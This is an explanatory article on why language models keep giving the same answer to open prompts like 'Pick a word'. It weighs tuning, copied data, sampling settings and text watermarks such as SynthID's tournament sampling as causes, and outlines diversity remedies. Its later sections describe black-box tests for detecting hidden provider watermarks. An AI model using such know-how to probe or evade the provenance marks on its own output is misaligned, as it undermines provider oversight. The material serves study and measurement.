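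The JSON replies remained identical in 91% of cases, which needs another explanation. JSON is a data format that puts a fixed label in front of each value. Even if two replies differ earlier, both must have the same label before the answer. Once that label fills the four-token context, the watermark uses the same pseudorandom numbers in both. Guo and colleagues call these fixed stretches of text template funnels. Phrases such as "The answer is" and common phrases in the reasoning can have the same effect.

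Their formula for the chance that two replies give the same answer is

P(match) = C + ρκ · (1 − C)

Here C is the ordinary collision probability, ρ is the chance that both replies reach the answer with the same context and neither has used that context before, and κ is the chance that they then use the same pseudorandom numbers. With a single key, κ is 1. If ρ is also 1, every pair matches. If ρ is 0.5, the three-word model matches in 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 69% of pairs. The product ρκ, which the researchers call agreement inflation, is the share of the gap between ordinary and complete agreement that the watermark closes.

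The formula assumes that the same probabilities and pseudorandom numbers always produce the same token. That is true of Gumbel-max, but a tournament with a limited number of rounds still ends in a random draw. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents Meta's own watermarking method, emphasizes this difference. It describes Gumbel-max as fully deterministic and says that SynthID "resolves the determinism" with its tournament.

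Tournament sampling made models repeat answers in tests by Guo and colleagues, but less often than Gumbel-max did. They used their own implementation, with 30 rounds and four-token contexts. When models reasoned before answering TriviaQA questions, all ten replies were identical in 27.1% of cases on average across five models. The figure was 67.2% for their version of Gumbel-max with one key, and about 0.5% for methods that keep the replies independent. Across both TriviaQA formats, the tournament closed 43.8% of the gap to complete agreement, compared with 85.4% for Gumbel-max. Sander and colleagues compare SynthID with their own method on a trade-off between diversity and detectability, which implies that SynthID's variety makes its watermark harder to detect.

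The effect was much smaller on school maths problems, where long reasoning gives the replies time to diverge. With Qwen2.5-7B, the tournament produced ten identical replies to at most about 1% of these problems. With Ministral-3-8B, the final answers agreed slightly less often with the watermark than without it.

None of these experiments tested a free choice. A trivia question has a right answer, so a model that knows it will repeat it with or without the watermark. The researchers also did not test the tournament on the short-answer format, which is the closest to "Pick a word". Its effect there could be larger than 27.1%, because the contexts have little chance to diverge in a short answer.

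### Why providers don't use a new key each time

A new key for every reply would remove the coupling, but a detector would then have to try every key. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this increases false alarms. If testing one key wrongly flags a text with probability p₀, then testing M keys at the same threshold wrongly flags it with probability 1 − (1 − p₀)^M. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per key and 100 keys, that probability is 63%. A provider can raise the threshold to compensate, but then the detector misses more watermarked text.

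Providers therefore use few keys, and the software eventually uses the same combination of secret key and context twice. Wu and colleagues call this a key collision and argue that it is inevitable because the number of combinations is finite. Ordinary prose is far from exhausting them, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ different four-token contexts. But when a prompt is repeated, the first collision comes with the second request.

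They also prove that no watermark can keep several replies independent once collisions occur. Only a watermark with no signal would have no bias. Their example is a user who asks for a new reply and gets the same text back. With Gumbel-max, the same prompt and key always produce the same first token. The proof also applies to tournament sampling, where the size of the bias depends on how much of the choice the key determines.

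### The dispute over Claude

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, critics and defenders argued mostly about its effect on the quality of a single reply. Anthropic says the watermark does not affect the quality of Claude's output. It compares the method to a board game whose players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen digit, instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as random, but someone who knows the digits can later recognise the moves.

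The technology writer Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, objects that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. He wants a model to choose the best word every time, not one that helps to carry a hidden signal. However, the method he describes sorts words into "green" and "red" lists and makes the green ones slightly more likely. This can change the average distribution, which tournament sampling in its usual form leaves unchanged. He also assumes that without a watermark the model would choose the best word, when it would draw one at random.

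Goedecke argues in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal* that if Claude gives "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%, users will get "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark. That is correct on average over many contexts, but for one context and one key, a strong watermark could produce the same word every time, and a user who keeps retrying the same sentence would notice.

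The analogies on this side of the argument leave out the case where the random numbers repeat. In Anthropic's analogy, players start each game at a new random digit of pi. Goedecke's replaces a coin flip with an encyclopedia word chosen by the current time, which also changes. But a watermark with a fixed key uses the same numbers whenever the same few words precede a choice.

Keyvan raises this problem, noting that a user who dislikes a suggested sentence and presses retry is more likely to see something similar. He adds that different prompts could be affected too, since any two texts that contain the same short phrase give the sampler the same context at that point. He argues that replies would not become more alike if the watermark only swapped one set of random numbers for another, but the new numbers repeat when the context does.

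Keyvan also reports a small test by Natzir Turrado, a technical consultant, who reproduced SynthID-Text on an open model with the paper's settings. Turrado gave the model the same prompt five times, asking for an account of a trip to the seaside. Four of the replies began almost identically with the watermark on, while three began differently with it off. A repeated first context would produce this pattern, but with five replies to one prompt, the difference could also be due to chance.

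Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* describes a larger test of a different question. Readers saw three replies to each of ten prompts and tried to pick the one with a SynthID-Text watermark. At first, 278 people averaged 3.92 correct answers, above the 3.33 expected from guessing. But the watermarked reply was option A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always chose A scored six. After Goedecke shuffled the options, 73 people averaged 3.4, and after about 4,700 responses the average was 3.44. Always choosing A would now score four, and he suspects that people who did this account for the small excess.

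Goedecke's quiz is good evidence that readers can't pick out a single watermarked reply. It does not test repetition, because readers never saw two watermarked replies to the same prompt. Goedecke mentions that replies to the same prompt tend to begin with the same few tokens. Only one in three replies in the quiz had a watermark, so a shared opening like the one Turrado saw does not have to come from a watermark.

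The TriviaQA experiments measured how much the tournament reduces accuracy when a system combines several replies. The most common of ten answers was right 3.7 percentage points less often on average. Each reply on its own should still be as accurate as before, on average over keys, but the ten answers partly duplicate one another, which causes the loss. Anthropic's statement can therefore be true of each reply while Keyvan's is true of a series of them. How much variety Claude loses depends on settings that Anthropic has not published.

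### Would two models agree more often?

A watermark can make one model repeat an answer without making different models agree. Suppose two companies watermark their models with different keys. If the first model picks word w with probability P(w) under its key, and the second picks it with probability Q(w) under its own, the two models pick the same word with probability Σ P(w)Q(w).

If the companies choose their keys independently, the average of P(w)Q(w) over keys equals the average of P(w) times the average of Q(w). Because the watermark is non-distortionary, these averages are the models' original probabilities, p(w) and q(w). The expected match rate is therefore Σ p(w)q(w), the same as without watermarks. The same argument works for an answer of several tokens if the watermark is single-sequence non-distortionary.

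The match rate for a particular pair of keys can still be far from the average. If both models have the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each watermark is so strong that only one word remains under its key, the two models either match every time or never match. Across all pairs of keys, 38% produce a match, which is also the match rate for independent draws. Two companies' models could agree by luck, but luck can't be relied on to bring more than twenty laboratories to the same word.

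A shared key would be different. If two models used the same key, the same way of building contexts and the same numbering of tokens, they would receive the same pseudorandom numbers for the same words. For Gumbel-max, Guo and colleagues give a lower limit on how often they would then match:

(1 − D) / (1 + D)

where D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one model and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the other, D is 0.1. The models would match at least 82% of the time, compared with 37% for independent draws.

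Competing companies have good reason not to share a key, because a detector couldn't tell their models apart if they did. Anthropic says that another company's AI would have a different key and might use a different method. Models from the same company are more likely to share a key. Anthropic refers to "our key" in the singular but does not say whether every Claude model uses it. If they all do, and if they also assign the same numbers to the same tokens, the watermark could make Claude models agree with one another more often.

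Even a watermark key shared within a model family could not explain a word shared across the industry. The largest family in Parikh's census is GPT, with 16 of the 105 models. If a shared key made all 16 always answer "serendipity" when they otherwise never would, the word's share would rise by about 15 percentage points, but its actual share is 46%.

A watermark can increase matches even less when models strongly favour one word. Two models that each give "serendipity" a probability of 0.97 and "lantern" 0.03 already match 94% of the time without a watermark, so a shared key could add at most six percentage points.

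### Evidence from the models themselves

Models also converge without a provider's watermark. Parikh ran several open models on his own machine and measured the entropy of their answers in each of the 96 categories. For OLMo 3.1 32B, average entropy fell from 3.19 bits in the base model to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.09 at the end of training. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, it fell from 3.41 bits to 2.04, while the share of answers matching the census's most common answer rose from 15% to 40%. A watermark also can't explain the probabilities that Ansari read directly from open models, such as gemma's 0.9996 for 17, because it acts only after the model has calculated them.

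These models show that convergence doesn't require a watermark, but commercial models might still give different answers without one. The finished OLMo 3.1 32B gives "serendipity" far less often than most commercial models do.

The models already gave much the same answers in July 2026, before Anthropic announced its watermark. Parikh put 31 of the prompts to 44 models that month, and 41 of those models were still available in September and October. He compared the models' pooled answers from the two periods using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The average was 0.031 bits per category, compared with 0.028 between two random halves of the same runs. The most common answer changed in only two categories, from sapphire to diamond for gemstones and from ant to butterfly for insects.

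This is not a clean test of models before and after watermarking. Google DeepMind (2024) announced text watermarking for the Gemini app and website two years before the first runs, so if the Gemini connections in the census also carry it, they carried it in both periods. All 44 models were in service by July, and Anthropic said in mid-August that it would add the watermark to older Claude models over the coming months, so some or all of the Claude models may have had no watermark in either period.

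Pooling also hides the most likely effect of a watermark, which is that one model repeats itself more while the others stay the same. That would hardly change the combined distribution of 41 models. The drift figure is evidence that the models' shared favourites did not arise between July and October, but it doesn't measure whether any one model became more repetitive.

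## What makes the answers vary again?

Models asked for an unusual answer tend to give the same unusual answer. When Parikh asked 44 models to "Name an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. The models named 12 different fruits, compared with four when he asked them just for a fruit.

The request did add some variety. Two answers for an unusual fruit match a little over 31% of the time, compared with about 70% for an ordinary fruit, where 83% of the answers in the full census were apple. But much of the change is a move from one favourite to another, since durian is as standard an example of an unusual fruit as apple is of a fruit.

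Everyday advice follows the same pattern. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers from 65 models made by 30 companies. Asked for a book that will change your life, the models chose *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. Asked what to study, they chose computer science 90% of the time. When Collier told them to avoid the obvious answer, they switched to the same second answer. The answers changed when he added something other users would not supply, such as details of a personal situation or a random number to choose with. The experiment is one person's work, though an independent recount of the data found the same pattern with slightly different figures.

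These results show that tuning has not erased the rarer answers. At least eight of the 12 unusual fruits never came up when the same models named an ordinary fruit, but the models named them when the prompt changed.

### Asking for several answers at once

The answers in a list normally differ, so asking for five at once produces some variety. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user also asks the model for each answer's probability. Their standard prompt requests five responses sampled at random from the full distribution. A variant requests responses from the tails, each with a probability below 0.10.

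"Verbalized Sampling" argues that preference tuning narrows a model's replies toward the most likely one, but that the most likely reply depends on the prompt. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", the most likely reply is the most typical joke. For a request for five jokes with their probabilities, it is a distribution of jokes, which may resemble the one the base model learned in pretraining.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked for US states. Direct requests kept returning the same few states, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a collection of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12).

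In creative writing, the method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more than the smaller models in their families.

Stating the probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a prompt that simply asks for all the answers. The table shows the percentage of possible answers a model covered when it could give up to 100 answers.

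| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, in the user's message | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| All answers with probabilities, in the user's message | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| All answers, in the system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| All answers with probabilities, in the system prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

The last row uses the original verbalized sampling prompt, which did worse for both models than the plain request in the first row. For GPT-4o, the position of the request mattered more than whether it mentioned probabilities.

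Both kinds of list produce answers that a model seldom gives when asked for only one, which is evidence that rare answers remain available after tuning. The result for US states is weaker evidence that the base model's preferences remain too. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 distribution while always giving the same answer, so a model might describe how common the states are without being able to sample them in those proportions.

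A list also doesn't guarantee that two conversations will differ, because the model may write the same five words every time. If each user picks one of the five at random, two users will pick the same word 20% of the time, but then the randomness comes from the users.

### Forty copies of one model

In November 2026, an experiment tested whether copies of a model can avoid one another's answers. Artificial Wasteland, a project that instances of Claude build, describes the experiment in *The Same Dice*. The project asked 320 fresh instances of one Claude model to make seven small choices, such as picking a whole number from 1 to 100. It split them into eight groups of 40 and gave each group different instructions. No instance could see another's answers.

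| Instruction | Most common numbers | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 37 (40 times) | 1 |
| Give the answer most others will give | 42 (37 times), 50 (3) | 2 |
| Give an answer few others will give | 60 (18 times), 76 (5) | 14 |
| The same, with a warning that the surroundings are shared | 58 and 86 (9 times each), 61 (6) | 14 |
| The same, with a private token | none more than twice | 32 |
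| The same, with a name | none more than 3 times | 35 |
| The same, with a shuffled list | none more than 3 times | 31 |
| The same, with tools allowed | none more than 4 times | 33 |

Forty rolls of a hundred-sided die would give about 33 different numbers on average (100 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰)). The last four groups came close to that.

Most instances that had to differ without help looked for something random in their surroundings, found a session identifier and worked out a number from it by hand. But all 40 had the same identifier, and 18 arrived at 60. Based on the published counts, two instances in this group matched about 22% of the time, down from 100% when they just answered. The warning about shared surroundings lowered this only to 12% or 13%.

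The model could therefore easily give a number other than 37, but nothing differed between the copies. An instruction to be different is the same for every copy, so copies that reason about it in the same way can reach the same answer. Giving each copy a private token makes their answers differ, even though the model's weights and its default number have not changed.

The instances also misjudged their own habits. One that had to match the others said that this model typically answers 7, 42 and Paris when given no further instructions. The instances that were given none answered 7, 37 and, in 39 of 40 cases, Lisbon. A model that tries to avoid its usual answer may therefore avoid the wrong one.

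Numbers are an easy case because a model can produce them without remembering rare examples. The experiment shows that private randomness can stop copies of a model from giving the same answer, but it doesn't show how many different words the model could produce.

### Letting the model make its own seed

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) gets this randomness from the model's own sampling. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and then use it to choose an answer. Suppose the choice is between rock, paper and scissors, and the model writes "k7Q". The characters' standard codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, which selects the first option, rock.

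The string needn't be perfectly random. Suppose each character is independent and has an even code with probability 0.7. A single character would then be a poor coin, but the sum of n codes is even with probability

(1 + 0.4ⁿ) / 2

This is 0.58 for two characters, 0.505 for five and 0.50005 for ten. Characters that a model writes depend on one another, so Misaki and Akiba also prove a result for such strings, using a different calculation called a hash function. Both results require the characters to vary, because a model that wrote the same string every time would also give the same answer every time.

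They tested GPT-4o on a coin that should land heads 30% of the time and tails 70%. Without the method, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target was 0.117 (in nats) in all ten rounds of 100 calls, which is the value for answering tails every time. With the method, it fell to 0.010. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.070 to 0.0015, about the same as an ordinary random number generator, which scored 0.0019 rather than 0 because 100 flips rarely match the odds exactly.

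The gains were smaller for open-ended requests. On NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's replies are, DeepSeek-R1 gave 4.70 different answers in eight tries when the prompt only asked for diverse output. With a random string, it gave 6.19. Rewording the prompt gave 5.63, and raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 gave 5.57. The random string did not reduce quality compared with the ordinary prompt. The benchmark's utility score rose from 5.17 to 5.92, although the higher temperature scored slightly better, at 6.03.

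In the reasoning Misaki and Akiba examined, the model usually listed candidates and used the string to pick one. For creative requests, it more often built a template and filled each part separately. Open-ended requests gain less than coin flips because the model still has to generate the candidates. The string can make the choice among them fair, but different models may generate the same ones.

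Even so, the method can reduce agreement between models as well as repetition within them. If two models list the same 20 words and each pick one at random with equal probability, they match only 5% of the time.

The results also show that ordinary sampling is random enough to vary the answer, and that a capable model can use this randomness. If the model writes a string first, sampling picks the string's characters, and the model has weaker preferences among characters than among answers.

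Small models, typically those with fewer than 8 billion parameters, often fail to carry out the arithmetic. Some models use only the first character of their string, so if that character is nearly always the same, the answer barely varies. A Gumbel-max watermark could cause a similar failure, because with one key and the same starting context, the model would write the same "random" string in every conversation. A fresh string from the user would avoid this. Misaki and Akiba found that such strings also improve sampling, though less than the model's own strings do when the target odds are uneven.

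### Unrelated words in the prompt

Adding randomness to a prompt can help even when the model isn't told how to use it. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) put a random word in front of requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They asked four models 100 such questions, 100 times each, at temperature 0.9, and counted the different items each model gave for a question. A model that gave the same ten names every time would have a count of 10.

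| Model | Median different items, plain request | With a random word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 35 |
| Mistral Large | 21 | 26 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 18 |

A random word contains no information about which actors exist, so the extra answers must come from what the model has already learned. For Gemma, the result is good evidence that the weights still contain a wide range of answers and that a small change of context can bring it out. Claude may have gained little because it ignored the word, which the prompt didn't instruct it to use, so its small gain doesn't show that it has learned fewer actors' names.

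Gemma gave about as many different items with ten random words as with one. Agrawal and Goyal noticed no drop in quality, but they did not measure accuracy, so some of the additional items could be wrong.

A more controlled approach is to choose part of the answer at random before prompting the model. *SimpleStrat* (2024) divides the possible answers into groups, estimates how likely each group should be, and randomly chooses which group to prompt for. The variety comes from this choice as well as from temperature, so the method can work even when the model strongly favours one answer to each prompt.

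### Training models to vary

Prompts leave the model's usual answer unchanged for everyone who doesn't use them. To change it, developers have to train the model differently.

In ordinary preference tuning, the reward for a reply doesn't depend on the model's replies in other conversations. Misaki and Akiba describe several methods that change this or change which replies earn a high reward. DARLING adds a learned measure of diversity to the quality reward, while DivPO trains on preferences for replies that are both rare and good. Another approach adds an entropy bonus, weighted separately from the KL penalty.

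The objective from the discussion of preference tuning shows what an entropy bonus can do and why it may lower quality. The following calculation is original. If λ is the weight of the bonus, the best distribution becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+λ)) · exp(r(y)/(β+λ))

A larger λ flattens the starting model's preferences, but it also weakens the effect of rewards. Suppose the starting probabilities of the three words are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, β is 0.1, and raters' preference for familiar text has a weight of 0.3. The last column compares two replies that start out equally likely and equally familiar, one of which is better and earns 0.5 more reward.

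| Entropy bonus λ | Share of "serendipity" | Chance of a match | Odds of the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 76% | 148 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 50% | 12 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 38% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 35% | 1.9 to 1 |

At 0.3, the bonus exactly cancels the raters' preference for familiar words and restores the starting proportions, but it also makes the worse reply much more common. Rewarding replies for being both rare and good partly avoids this problem, because a bad reply gets no bonus for being unusual.

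*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) takes another approach, called MoDA, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to answer differently depending on a marker in its input. The model can still strongly favour one answer for each marker, but its answers vary overall if the software varies the marker. As with the private tokens in the Claude experiment, something outside the model has to differ between conversations.

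Supervised fine-tuning can also teach variety directly. Training on a dataset that pairs "Pick a word" with 1,000 different words equally often would, if the model learned it perfectly, reduce the chance of a match to 0.1%. Even a single unusual example can weaken a favourite, as Fortier and colleagues found with their cupcake metaphor. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also treats this kind of training as a remedy.

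Varied answers after such training are weaker evidence of what survived earlier tuning than varied answers from a prompt, because the new training may have taught the rare answers again. The same caution applies to the varied answers of DeepSeek v3.2.

Parikh predicts that models released after the census will give more varied answers as a group, or say "serendipity" less often, than the earlier trend suggests. A model can say "serendipity" less often without its own answers becoming more varied. For example, a developer could train it to say "lantern" every time, which would reduce its agreement with other models but leave it just as repetitive.

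## How can the causes be told apart?

A model that answers "lantern" in twenty separate conversations may give that word a much higher probability than any other, or its software may be repeating the same random choice each time. The replies look identical in both cases, so to find the cause, a tester has to change one thing at a time and see whether the word changes.

The table shows what to expect if only one cause is at work.

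| Cause | Higher temperature (if the provider applies it) | Base version of the same model | Model from an unrelated laboratory | Reworded prompt | Different phrase before the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite from pretraining | Slightly more variety | Same favourite, less often | Often the same word | Favourite may change | Same word |
| SFT or preference tuning | Slightly more variety | Much more variety | Same word only if data or raters' tastes are similar | Favourite may change | Same word |
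| Copied data | Slightly more variety | Word rare or absent | Same word if it learned from the same source | Favourite may change | Same word |
| Low temperature or a tight cut-off | Much more variety | Also repetitive with the same settings | Its own favourite | Favourite may change | Same word |
| Strong watermark | Still repeats, perhaps with another word | Also repetitive with the same key | No extra agreement on average if the keys differ | Still repeats, perhaps with another word | Word changes with the phrase |

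Several causes would produce mostly the same results, so one test is rarely enough to tell them apart. The easier tests come first because they can make the harder ones unnecessary.

### Repeating the request

The tester starts by sending the same request many times, each time in a new conversation. If a model gives its favourite with probability q, the chance of n identical answers is qⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the combined probability of all other answers:

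1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Identical answers in a row | Other answers could still total |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twenty identical answers are therefore compatible with a model that gives a different answer one time in seven. Such a model would give the same answer in only about 74% of pairs of conversations. The census used eight runs per prompt, which can show that a model tends to repeat itself but not how strongly.

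The formula assumes independent draws. If a watermark uses the same pseudorandom numbers in all twenty conversations, the twenty answers may be equivalent to a single draw, in which case they are almost useless for estimating how often the model would choose other words.

Repeating a longer request, such as one for a 300-word story, on the same connection can reveal some technical causes. A model with a favourite word will still phrase the story differently each time. If the whole story comes back unchanged, the likely causes are greedy decoding, a fixed seed or a response cache. If several stories begin identically and then diverge, a watermark may be starting each reply from the same context, although a stock opening would produce the same pattern.

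### Probabilities and temperature

The quickest way to tell whether the model or its sampler is causing the repetition is to read the token probabilities, if the weights are public or the provider returns the probabilities. The tester multiplies the probabilities of the word's tokens, as Ansari did for numbers, and compares the result with the replies. If the network gives "lantern" a probability of 0.97, twenty replies in a row will be "lantern" 54% of the time, so the network's probability is enough to explain such a run. At 0.5, this would happen in only about one in a million sets of twenty replies, so something after the network must be repeating the choice, such as a low temperature, a fixed seed, a cache or a watermark.

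Without the probabilities, the tester can try changing the temperature, but many providers ignore that setting. A control prompt such as "Name a virtue" can check for this. If the answers vary at temperature 1 and just as much at a requested temperature of 0, the setting probably has no effect, and the same test on "Pick a word" is uninformative.

Where the temperature setting works, raising it should weaken even a strong favourite. If there are only two possible words, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the favourite's probability to 0.85 and the chance of twenty identical answers from 54% to 4%. A Gumbel-max watermark that starts from the same context would still give twenty identical answers, although the new probabilities might change which word it repeats.

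Anthropic warns that some older Claude models may lose the watermark at other temperatures. On those models, any extra variety could come from the flatter distribution or from the missing watermark.

### Comparing models and prompts

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show whether a favourite word appeared before or after tuning. The safest way is to compare how both versions rank a fixed list of candidate words, as Parikh did. If both rank "lantern" first, tuning at most strengthened an existing preference. If the tuned model ranks it first but the base model ranks it far down, tuning probably made it the favourite.

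A tester with access to the fine-tuning data can then search it for the word. One stray example is unlikely to create a completely new favourite, as Fortier and colleagues found with their food metaphors. Many examples would make copying plausible, but only a controlled training experiment could establish it.

Testing models from other laboratories shows whether they share the repeated word. These models should be built on different base models and preferably run by different hosting companies, because one host may run several open models with the same sampling software and settings. If unrelated models keep giving the same word, their separate seeds and watermark keys cannot be the reason. Similar human text, copied data and raters with similar tastes remain possible causes.

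Rewording the prompt tests how much the result depends on the exact wording. When Parikh dropped the one-word instruction, most shared favourites remained, but models' distinctiveness in the longer replies had a rank correlation of only 0.58 with their census scores. Judging a single model therefore requires testing it with several wordings.

Rewording the prompt doesn't rule out a watermark, because the keyed context may contain only tokens from the reply. Guo and colleagues added a random string to every prompt and still got ten identical short answers to 81% of trivia questions with vLLM's default watermark, compared with 36% without a watermark. To change the keyed context reliably, the tester has to change what the model writes.

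### Changing the text before the word

The decisive test for a keyed sampler is to have the model write a neutral phrase before its word. The prompt might be "Count from 31 to 36 in digits, then add any word on the same line." The tester varies the numbers and sends each prompt several times.

A collapsed model gives the same word after every phrase, while a strongly watermarked model with a varied distribution repeats one word after a given phrase but may switch to another when the phrase changes. This is because each new phrase changes the keyed context and so acts like a new draw. Over many phrases, the pooled answers of a non-distortionary watermark approach the model's own distribution.

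Two match rates summarise the result: how often two replies agree after the same phrase, and how often they agree after different phrases. The table gives the expected rates for two invented models. The varied model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the collapsed model gives two words probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03.

| Model and sampler | Same phrase | Different phrases |
|---|---|---|
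| Varied model, ordinary sampling | 38% | 38% |
| Collapsed model, ordinary sampling | 94% | 94% |
| Varied model, Gumbel-max with one key | 100% | 38% |
| Varied model, tournament that closes 44% of the gap | 65% | 38% |

The last row borrows the average effect that Guo and colleagues measured on trivia questions, which may differ for a free choice of word.

If W is the match rate for the same phrase and B the rate for different phrases, then

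(W − B) / (1 − B)

estimates how much of the gap between ordinary and complete agreement the keyed sampler closes. It is 0 for both models under ordinary sampling and 1 for Gumbel-max. For a collapsed model, B is already close to 1, so the two rates can barely differ and the estimate is unreliable. A prompt with more varied answers is then a better place to look for the watermark, though finding one there would not make it the cause of the repeated word.

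The phrases need some care:

- They should be longer than the keyed context and end in different tokens. If every phrase ends with "my word is", a short context will be the same after all of them.
- The prompt should describe the phrase without quoting it. One of vLLM's modes skips the watermark wherever a context already occurs in the prompt.
- No phrase should repeat itself, because repeated context masking could turn the watermark off just before the word.
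- The phrases should not suggest an answer. A model might well say "lucky" after a 7, with or without a watermark.

A fixed seed can produce a similar pattern, because a longer phrase means the word is chosen with a later number in the random series, which may change the word. A tester can tell the two causes apart by keeping the last dozen tokens before the word the same and changing the length of the text before them. A keyed sampler with a short context should still favour the same word, while a fixed seed may give a different one.

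### Published tests for hidden watermarks

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, built a statistical test on the same principle. Their prompt asks a model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence has an opening, such as "I bought", followed by one digit repeated several times. The digits fill the keyed context, so the opening lies outside it. The researchers collected 100 replies for each of the 90 combinations of ten openings and nine digits.

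The researchers first had to find a list of fruits from which the model didn't always pick the same one, since a watermark can't change the picks of a fully collapsed model. They then estimate how strongly the model favours one of the fruits in each combination and mark the unusually high and low values. If there is a watermark, these marks should line up with particular digits whatever the opening. To see how often chance produces an equally clear pattern, they shuffle the values 10,000 times. A run cost less than $3 on average at the GPT-4o prices of the time.

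The test was designed for watermarks that make a keyed set of "green" tokens more likely, but it also detected SynthID-Text on Google's open model Gemma-7B, with a median p-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. Like those watermarks, tournament sampling favours particular tokens whenever a context recurs. The test detected the watermark only when the number of digits equalled the length of the keyed context, probably because of masking, which turns the watermark off when a context repeats. If the context is four tokens long and the model writes five identical digits, the context before the fruit is the same as the one before the fifth digit, so the software chooses the fruit without the watermark.

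A phrase made of different tokens avoids this problem. The tester only has to make it long enough, which helps with Claude because Anthropic has not published its context length. Gloaguen and colleagues can also estimate the context length for green-list watermarks. They put a changing digit before a run of repeated digits and lengthen the run until the changing digit no longer affects the answer, which takes about 5,000 more requests.

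The researchers found no sign of SynthID-Text in Gemini 1.5 Flash when they used Google's programming interface (API). This agreed with Google's account that the watermark was in the Gemini app and website. They did not test the website, where they would have had to collect replies by hand. The result is evidence about one API in 2024, but only weak evidence about Gemini's website or about models released since the EU's marking rules took effect.

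They also ran the test on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark, with p-values of 0.998, 0.638 and 0.683. A high p-value doesn't prove that a watermark is absent. Another of their tests counts the different replies to one prompt to detect watermarks that reuse a fixed list of keys. If a watermark can start at only 256 places in its list, 1,000 requests should produce only about 251 different replies. Claude 3 showed no sign of a watermark, but its replies varied so little that the researchers had to lengthen them from 50 to 75 tokens so that ordinary repetition would not look like a watermark.

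These tests can miss a watermark if the software keeps a record of used contexts across replies. Gloaguen and colleagues have a separate test for such a record, which compares a model's choice between two fruits when the context is new and when it has already been used. This kind of watermark doesn't make replies repeat one another, so missing it matters little for explaining repetition.

*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method called Water-Probe, which combines several questions that have similar answers with several opening strings. One prompt, for example, asks the model to write "abcd" and then name a country with a large population. Suppose that changing the string makes India more likely and China less likely for one question. If a watermark caused the shift, the same change should have a similar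 effect on the other questions.

Water-Probe ranks the answers by frequency, finds how the ranks change between two strings, and measures how similar those changes are across questions. A value near 0 means the changes are unrelated, and 1 means they are proportional. On nine open models, the average similarity was 0.03 without a watermark, 0.85 with a Gumbel-max watermark, and between 0.37 and 0.55 with the other context-based watermarks. The Gumbel-max version used only one preceding token as its context. Liu and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text.

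Liu and colleagues used 10,000 samples in their main experiments, although 1,000 were enough for this version of the method on the model where they varied the sample size. Results for unwatermarked models fluctuated at temperatures below 0.5. Even without a watermark, the opening string can affect a model's answers, so they inferred a watermark only when the similarity was clearly above 0.1.

Using several keys makes a watermark harder to find this way and reduces repetition. With eight keys chosen at random and a Gumbel-max sampler, the varied model above would match itself in about 46% of pairs after the same phrase, instead of 100%.

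### An invented case

Suppose a closed model answers "Pick a word" with "lantern" in twenty out of twenty new conversations. If the draws are independent, all other words together have at most about 14% of the probability, with 95% confidence.

The provider doesn't return token probabilities, and the temperature test can't help because the model's answers to the control prompt "Name a virtue" are equally varied at temperatures 0 and 1. Models from five unrelated laboratories mostly say "serendipity", but this model says "lantern" every time, and does so again when the prompt is "Choose any word". The results so far could be explained by an unusual favourite that the model learned or by a watermark that repeats one draw.

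The tester now has the model write a number sequence before its word, using 20 different sequences and five conversations for each. For 16 of the sequences, all five replies contain the same word. For the other four sequences, four of the five replies agree. But the favoured word is "lantern" after nine sequences, "ember" after six and "harbour" after five. Across all 100 replies, "lantern" appears 45 times, "ember" 31 times and "harbour" 24 times.

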